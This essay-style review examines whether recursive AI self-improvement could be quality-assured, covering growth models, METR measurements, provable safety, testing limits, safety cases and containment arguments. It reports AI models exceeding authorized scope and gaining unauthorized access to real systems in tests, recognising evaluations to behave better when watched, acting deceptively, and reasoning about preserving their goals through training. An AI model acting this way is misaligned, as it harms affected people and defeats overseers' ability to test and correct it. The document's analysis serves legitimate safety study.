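*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) aims to replace speculation with tests that a data center operator could run. It proves that if capability always grows at least as fast as the equation gives for some p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than the date t* given earlier. Capability never becomes infinite if p is 1 or less and c stays bounded.

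To estimate p, operators would record benchmark scores over time and combine them into a single measure of capability. They would then plot the logarithm of that measure's rate of improvement against the logarithm of its level. The slope of the line is p. Jafari and colleagues would repeat this with a separate set of benchmarks to check whether the estimates agree. They would also track computing power, energy, data, bandwidth and money. Profits from AI can pay for more AI, but in their model this loop can run away only if returns on capital increase with scale and the company starts with enough capital.

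One proposal is to control growth with power caps, limits on data throughput, and evaluation gates, which are tests a system must pass before development continues. Operators would tighten these controls as the safety margin shrank and would shut the system down automatically if it crossed a threshold. In theory, the right controls can keep capability below a chosen ceiling.

Power and bandwidth are easy to measure, but capability isn't, and the proposed scale has serious problems. It uses the ratio of a system's errors on each task to the lowest possible error. Each unit of capability divides that ratio by about 2.7, so a system that starts with 20 times the minimum error is only about 3 units from a perfect score. No score on this scale can go to infinity, so nobody could use it to observe the blow-up in the theorem. Jafari and colleagues also define a singularity as improvement that becomes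 infinitely fast at a finite level, but the formula for t* does not cover that case.

The estimate of p also depends on where the capability scale starts, although Jafari and colleagues claim that it doesn't depend on how anyone weights the benchmarks or rescales the errors. For example, if a capability score grows exponentially, p is 1. If we add 10 to every value, the same data give an estimate of 11 at the moment when the original score is 1. The framework sets capability to zero on a reference date, so the logarithm of capability is undefined on that date.

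In the labor model above, a power cap would delay runaway growth but not prevent it, because computing power affects c but not p. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.25, cutting computing power to one-sixteenth would reduce c to one-eighth and move the blow-up date from 2 to 16. Physics sets a final limit, because erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy. But today's chips use far more than that minimum, so there is plenty of room for growth under a fixed power supply. Evaluation gates look more promising because people can refuse the next step without knowing p, provided that the tests detect what is wrong.

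### Are the growth assumptions reasonable?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that a singularity would follow. A singularity requires growth to keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, which he considers an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted past population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

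Thorstad's first specific reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and companies had to make up for it with far more labor and money. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the people working on them.

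This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but to rule out a runaway, β has to be at least as large as λ, and Thorstad doesn't show that it is. The chip industry's history even offers some support for the view that a runaway is possible. Progress stayed exponential for more than four decades because research effort grew fast enough, and AI might be able to supply that growth without more human researchers.

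Thorstad's second reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work can speed up without limit but the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. That would prevent a singularity. But Ord notes that speeding up AI research tenfold would pack a decade of progress into each year, which could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve didn't change. Safety reviewers would have a tenth of the time they have now. Thorstad's related point about physical limits has the same weakness, since it implies that growth will stop but not that it will stop soon.

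He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. Ord, who does not discuss Thorstad, shows why this depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, so a steady rise in Elo means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent are growing exponentially. Neither Elo nor odds is obviously the right scale for intelligence.

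Thorstad's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers suggested that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he observed that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person did not. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it is weak evidence about whether returns will hold up over many rounds of self-improvement. Ord's mathematics supports this objection. A singularity depends on growth over the entire range of capability, so measuring part of the range can neither confirm one nor, even if growth slows there, rule one out.

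Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that an intelligence explosion will continue for long enough to become a singularity, which is a good reason not to assume one. But this doesn't justify a developer skipping a safety check. Under the working definition, the developer needs evidence that the next step is safe, and doubts about a forecast of a singularity don't provide it.

Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has since produced one.

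### Longer tasks and faster research

METR measures AI models by their time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Most of the tasks involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

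Growth has also sped up. In January METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period it studied, but 131 days for models released since 2023. The new figure is equivalent to a doubling time of about 110 days.

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In March METR (2026) warned that its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, partly because it had only about 230 tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias hasn't been tested.

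A bigger uncertainty is how much the tasks leave out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers automatically in those fields, which makes it easier to train models for them. If deciding what to research next remains a human job, it could be the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

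Time horizons measure what AI can do, but not whether it is speeding up its own development. To study that, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

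Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this speedup, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

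Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued from this that coding tools alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output may not double the speed of progress, for the same reasons that λ can be less than 1.

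### Working back to the exponent

We can calculate p from these results only by assuming how much capability has grown, and the 16-fold gain used here is an invented figure. If a measure of capability grows 16-fold while its percentage growth rate doubles, then 16^(p−1) = 2, so p is 1.25. The table below repeats the calculation for four of METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic. The last column also assumes that capability is now growing fast enough to double in 3.6 months, and that p and c stay the same from then on.

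| Increase in growth rate | Implied p | Time left before the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.03 | 12.6 years |
| 1.4 times | 1.12 | 3.6 years |
| 1.9 times | 1.23 | 1.9 years |
| 2.9 times | 1.38 | 1.1 years |

These dates show how little we can conclude from the current measurements and are not forecasts. Equally reasonable readings of the same data give dates more than eleven years apart.

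The calculation also depends on the scale used to measure capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the general method behind such capability indexes, assumes that a single number can capture a model's capability and fits an S-shaped curve relating that number to the model's score on each benchmark. The resulting index resembles an Elo rating. A steady rise on this index is a straight line, so p is 0. Converting the index into odds makes the same rise exponential, so p is 1.

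Even on an agreed scale, a faster growth rate does not necessarily mean that p is above 1. Anthropic may have had a one-time gain when its researchers adopted AI coding tools. That would raise c, and growth would continue at a faster but steady exponential rate. A growth rate that keeps rising also does not prove that a singularity is coming. Ord describes capability that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued forever, capability would outgrow every exponential without becoming infinite on any date.

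A model's time horizon could become infinite if the model stopped making mistakes on METR's kinds of tasks, however long they were, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from experience. Ord would rather have companies report their generation times, since a singularity is impossible unless those shrink toward zero.

METR's findings do support the weaker conclusion that AI is probably helping Anthropic to improve AI, and that the effect is large enough for outsiders to detect. This matters for safety policy whatever the value of p. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it.

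In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report expressed less certainty, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

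On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its acceleration threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The public can do little to check the judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

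## Can each generation of AI be checked before it builds the next?

A company that finds AI is speeding up its research has a reason to check the next model more carefully, but it still has to decide what would count as evidence of safety. It could look for a mathematical proof, run tests, or write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A proof would give the most certainty, but nobody has proved that any large AI model is safe.

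### Proving that a system is safe

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGI. No machine, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a small program can check it, as with the power-grid controller. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, which avoids the weakness in Good's docility condition.

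Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it will meet a formal specification when run. Chips would run a program only after checking its proof, and other secure hardware would apply similar rules to machines. Suppose a terrorist group asks an AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and plans to spread it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the plot could fail at any of these steps.

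The plan also addresses a problem Rivelli left open, which is that a training program can pass every check and still produce an unpredictable neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly keep neural networks away from important equipment. Networks would discover useful methods, AI would rewrite those methods as ordinary code, and chips would run only the code. For networks that already work well, the two hoped to automate the rewriting through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behavior. That hope has weakened. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that his team was turning to safety work that could pay off within 18 months.

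Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what a safety guarantee would have to contain:

- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI affects everything around it, including what people don't know about those effects.
- **A safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

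For the power-grid controller, the world model would describe generators, lines, weather and demand. The specification would include the limits of 49.8 and 50.2 hertz. The verifier would try to prove that no combination of faults in the model could push the frequency outside those limits. If the engineers forgot to model the neighboring grid's controller, the proof would remain valid for the model, but the blackout could still happen.

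In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing the code and proving that it met the specification. People had done both for a small operating system core called seL4, but only with "gargantuan effort". AI has since become far better at writing proofs, as OpenAI's October papers show. Proofs about software tend to be long and tedious rather than ingenious, so they probably suit AI even better.

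This leaves the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI must never take an action that may plausibly harm a human. Stating this rule formally would require mathematical definitions of harm and causation, and neither is easy to define in general. Still, people can read a specification, argue about it and amend it.

The world model looks harder still. Under their definition, it should cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification. A superintelligence would affect the world through people's beliefs, through markets and through inventions that don't exist yet. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Human behavior is probably a bigger problem than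 physics, since no equations describe it well enough to support a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: overestimate the danger wherever the model is uncertain. A drone's designers could allow for any wind up to hurricane strength and still prove that the drone would never enter a crowded stadium, as long as it stays on the ground in bad weather. This approach is harder to apply to an AI that advises a finance ministry, because if its world model assumed the worst possible reaction to every piece of advice, the verifier would approve nothing.

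Progress since 2024 has mostly been on separate parts of the problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes methods for learning a world model from experience while measuring how much error its simplifications introduce. Other methods let an agent improve its behavior with a guarantee that each change is safe, given what it has learned about its surroundings. The paper's larger proposal, that agents should build world models that people can formally check as they go, is still a research agenda.

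For now, proof is most useful for the equipment around an AI. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. A system with that property would be much harder to break out of or into. But the proof wouldn't help if the AI persuaded an employee to lend it a password, because the credentials would be valid.

### What a clean test record is worth

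Engineers have not always had theory to rely on. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better understanding of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. AI developers are closer to the position of the 1870s engineers, because they have no theory that predicts how a new model will behave and so have to test it.

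Statisticians have a simple formula for what a clean record shows. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of tasks and testers pick n tasks independently and at random. The chance that the model passes them all is:

(1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time.

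A thousand tests without a failure show that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If customers gave the model ten million tasks a day, it could still fail 30,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

Such a record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than three times per million miles on average. Dalrymple and colleagues write that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles, but a car that failed exactly that often, on average, would still have a 37% chance of a clean run. They rightly add that even this estimate holds only if conditions stay the same. For example, other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they got used to them.

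### When a model recognizes the test

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. But a model that can recognize when it is being evaluated, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better when it thinks somebody is checking.

Suppose a model recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. If it passes 1,000 tests, only about 100 of them measure its ordinary behavior, so the upper limit testers can put on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognizes every test, its results show nothing about its ordinary behavior, since a model that failed every real task would get the same score. Testers usually don't know how many tests a model recognizes, because it can recognize a test without mentioning it.

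Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. A failure this common is easy to find, but if the model had had only a one-in-fifty chance of misbehaving in each run, the testers would have had a 42% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 43 runs.

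The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate may have fallen because Anthropic had improved the models' behavior or because the models had become better at spotting tests.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured and they were connected to the open internet. So developers can't make models safe just by persuading them that everything is a test.

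Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these cases, but the search missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. It found the fourth while preparing transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no more cases of similar severity. The wider search is reassuring, but it relied on a Claude model to judge Claude models, and they may share blind spots.

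### How errors build up over generations

Even if each check is good, a long enough series of them becomes unreliable. If each of fifty generations of AI has a 99% chance of meeting the stated safety standard, the chance that all fifty meet it is 0.99^50, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, each generation would need about a 99.9% chance.

This calculation assumes that each generation has the same 1% chance of a new fault, regardless of how the earlier ones turned out. If that assumption is wrong, the overall chance of success could be higher or lower. Suppose all fifty generations depend on one method of checking, and there is a 1% chance that the method doesn't work. Then they succeed or fail together, and the overall chance stays at 99%. But checks may also get less reliable as the systems get smarter than the people running them, which would lower the overall chance.

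Correcting faults later makes a bigger difference. The last two rows of this table assume that whenever one generation is faulty, developers have some chance of repairing the fault in the next.

| Assumption | Chance that the fiftieth generation is sound |
|---|---|
| 99% at every step, no repair | 61% |
| 99.9% at every step, no repair | 95% |
| 99% at first, falling by 0.1 points at each step, no repair | 17% |
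| 99% at every step, 10% chance of repairing a fault | 91% |
| 99% at every step, 50% chance of repairing a fault | 98% |

With repair, the chance levels off instead of sinking toward zero, which means the goals are stable. Fairly poor repair helps more here than much better checks, which suggests that developers should work hard to keep AI systems correctable.

However, the last row still shows a 39% chance that at least one of the fifty generations was faulty. That risk is tolerable if a faulty generation does only damage that people can learn from, but not if a single one could cause what Wood calls ruin or prevent anyone from repairing its successor.

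Nobody could establish a figure like 99.9% from the track record of past generations. After nine sound generations in a row, the chance of a fault in each could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Supporting 99.9% would take about 3,000 sound generations. Running thousands of tests on a single generation doesn't solve this, since one blind spot could affect them all. The confidence would have to come from knowing how developers made the system and why that method prevents faults, as it does with aircraft bolts.

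### Can a machine trust its successor?

A machine that could prove its successor safe would not need a track record. In the 2000s the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might keep its goals through many rounds of self-modification by verifying each change with extreme reliability, much as engineers prove chip designs correct with the help of computers. He and Marcello Herreshoff studied a version of this idea in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves building a successor with the same goals, which then does the same, like a pattern repeating across a tiled floor.

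Their simplest agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, which we can call T. Now suppose that it considers building a smarter successor that would follow the same policy, using the same T. It runs into trouble in four steps:

1. The agent can't predict what a smarter successor will do, so it can't check the successor's actions one by one. It needs a general argument that covers them all.
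2. It knows that the successor will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that the action really will be safe, it needs a principle of trust: if there is a proof in T that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
4. Since the agent relies only on proofs in T, it has to prove this principle in T as well.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks the fourth step. Löb showed that, for any statement S, if T proves "if S is provable in T, then S is true", then T also proves S. An agent that could prove the principle of trust for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones such as "draining a reactor's coolant is safe", so its proofs would be worthless.

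The simplest case is S = "0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, the statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means T is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel had already shown that a system like T cannot contain a proof of its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The agent can get around this obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms. If T consists of a smaller system plus the axiom that everything provable in the smaller system is true, the agent can trust a successor that uses the smaller system. But the successor has lost an axiom, and its own successor would have to lose another. A lineage that started with fifty such axioms would run out after fifty generations, and each generation would be able to prove less than the last, even though the aim is to build more capable systems.

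Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions in which the axioms never run out, but they thought these only partly addressed the underlying problem. Garrabrant and colleagues used probability instead of certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes their program, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually learns to trust its own future judgments. This result applies in the long run, so a developer can't use it to judge whether the next generation can be trusted.

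A third approach is to use a fixed checker that is not part of the lineage. The obstacle arises when an agent has to trust whatever its successor will prove. A fixed checker avoids this because it only has to confirm that one particular program never sends a forbidden command. Tegmark and Omohundro's chips would work this way. People would decide whether to trust the checker, and it could be changed only through a formal procedure such as a vote. The lineage could then become much smarter without anyone having to rely on its judgment, at least for the properties that people had managed to specify.

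Löb's theorem has very little bearing on today's AI models, which don't act on proofs. It rules out one kind of certainty about successors, but it does not show that their goals will drift. Whether they drift depends partly on training.

### What training passes on

Developers give a model its goals by training it on examples and rewarding some kinds of behavior. Training can't cover every situation, so developers depend on the model to generalize, or apply what it learned to situations it hasn't seen. Hardly any training examples resemble a model designing its own successor.

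The best recent evidence is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's test score, but not its results on separate audits.

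That last finding matters for anyone who checks AI models, because a safety test protects people best when developers don't train models to pass it. If a model fails a test and its developers train it on similar cases until it passes, they make the test much less informative and may not change anything else.

In December, Lindsey was less hopeful about alignment training in general. He wrote that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found some methods that generalized well and one that didn't. So a developer checking a model before it builds the next one can't assume that training worked everywhere because it worked in the cases examined.

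In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that this Chinese model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted.

This could make good goals more stable, since small errors in training may die out if a model has the right goals and tries to preserve them. But Apollo Research warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A faulty model that behaved this way would resist repair, which the encouraging rows of the table depend on. Developers would probably do better with models that let people change their goals, even if this made the goals a little less stable.

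### Safety cases in practice

Developers can't prove a model safe or rely on tests alone, so some now combine several kinds of evidence. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the company's deployed models as practice for possible future requirements. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

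Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this much further. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have escaped notice. To support the second claim, the report cites experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Other claims concern how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to prevent harm if a model is misaligned.

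Such an argument allows one piece of evidence to make up for another's weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two safeguards each miss one attack in a hundred, and they fail independently, both will miss only one in 10,000. But a model that could recognize when it was being observed might get past both at once, in which case the second safeguard would add almost nothing. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also acknowledges that capabilities may change suddenly with scale, which would undermine the evidence from earlier models.

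In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low, but they thought the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

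If their explanation is correct, the argument holds only while models' capabilities are limited. Limited capability is a good reason to think a model safe, but recursive self-improvement would remove that limit. The safety case would then rest on the parts that METR found inadequate.

METR had raised similar concerns in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, which had missed some minor misaligned behavior that METR knew of. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

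Quality assurance also means controlling production. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses several lapses that Anthropic admits in the August report. In one case, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run. It also repeatedly exposed models' written reasoning to the pressure of grading. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its real reasons. Anthropic deserves credit for keeping and publishing these records, but a manufacturer of bolts with similar records would scrap some batches.

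### How much can outsiders check?

Outside reviewers often see only what the company chooses to show them. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for a preliminary check of the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

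The timing of reviews is also a problem. Companies usually commission them when they release a model to the public, but a model can help build its successor long before then. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looked much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at release. Its later study of research speed at Anthropic came closer to this, but Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Details that would let the public judge whether self-improvement is safe may also help rivals improve their own AI faster.

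Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to escape human control. She also says companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants outside groups to work more like scientists, proposing hypotheses about risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could judge how good the evaluators are. Her argument is persuasive, because developers can't use a safety standard to decide whether an AI may build its successor if nobody can measure whether the AI meets it.

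### Stopping a model at the gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the clearest written rules about when to stop. It sets capability thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. A group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, which senior management can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the process.

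On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Later that month, after the first of two pauses in training, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. The paper described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

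By November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and the company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The review before internal use is especially important here because internal use is when a model can start working on its successor.

In one well-documented case, a model failed such a check. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI gave up a flagship release during fierce competition, which shows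 that an AI company can hold back a model that fails its checks, at least for a while.

In November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed testing and may be better behaved. If OpenAI fixed the underlying cause of the deception, quality assurance worked as it should. If it mainly trained the new model on the kinds of case that GPT-6.1 had failed, Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement may not extend far beyond the test. Shelving a release keeps a model away from customers, but it does not by itself stop researchers from using that model to write code or training data for the next one.

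OpenAI's practice meets part of the working definition of a quality-assured singularity. OpenAI names the steps, requires a review before each one, and has shown that it will refuse a step. But "sufficiently" reduced risk is not a stated standard in the engineer's sense, because two careful reviewers could apply it to the same model and disagree. Anthropic publishes a more detailed argument, but METR does not think it is strong enough to rule out misalignment.

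Some of the evidence that a model is safe to release also comes only after its release. METR said in March that it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Relying on that record was reasonable for a model of limited ability. If a model could do irreparable harm, its developer would have to reach the same confidence before releasing it.

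## Are there arguments that control is impossible?

Some writers think no developer could ever reach that confidence. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "impossible" can mean either that somebody has proved a thing impossible from stated axioms or only "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants to show that full control is impossible in the first sense.

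Impossibility arguments also differ in what they rule out. Some would rule out only complete certainty that a system is safe. Others would rule out any assured transition, because no step could meet even a modest standard. Only the second kind would make a quality-assured singularity impossible under the working definition, since a stated standard could allow, say, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step.

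### What the halting problem rules out

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect predictor existed. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the predictor to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When somebody gives the contrary program its own text, the predictor's answer must be wrong, so no perfect predictor can exist.

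Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned this into an argument about AI. They imagine a program that runs some other program, T, in isolation and then harms people if T ever finishes. It does harm exactly when T stops. Anyone who could always tell whether a program will do harm could therefore solve the halting problem. The full argument has three premises:

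1. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. A superintelligence must be able to run any program, and its input is as complex as the state of the world.
3. To contain a superintelligence, people must be able to decide in advance whether what it is about to do is harmful.

It follows, they conclude, that no procedure can guarantee containment.

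The first premise is a theorem, and a special case of a more general result that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, no single procedure can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about what a program does for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. The question could be whether the program harms people, or whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. Alfonseca and colleagues add that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, because whether a program is superintelligent is a question of the same kind.

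The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at the University of Cambridge, gave the main reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER argues that engineers could, in principle, build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. In *On Controllability of AI*, a later version of his paper, Yampolskiy also notes that the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

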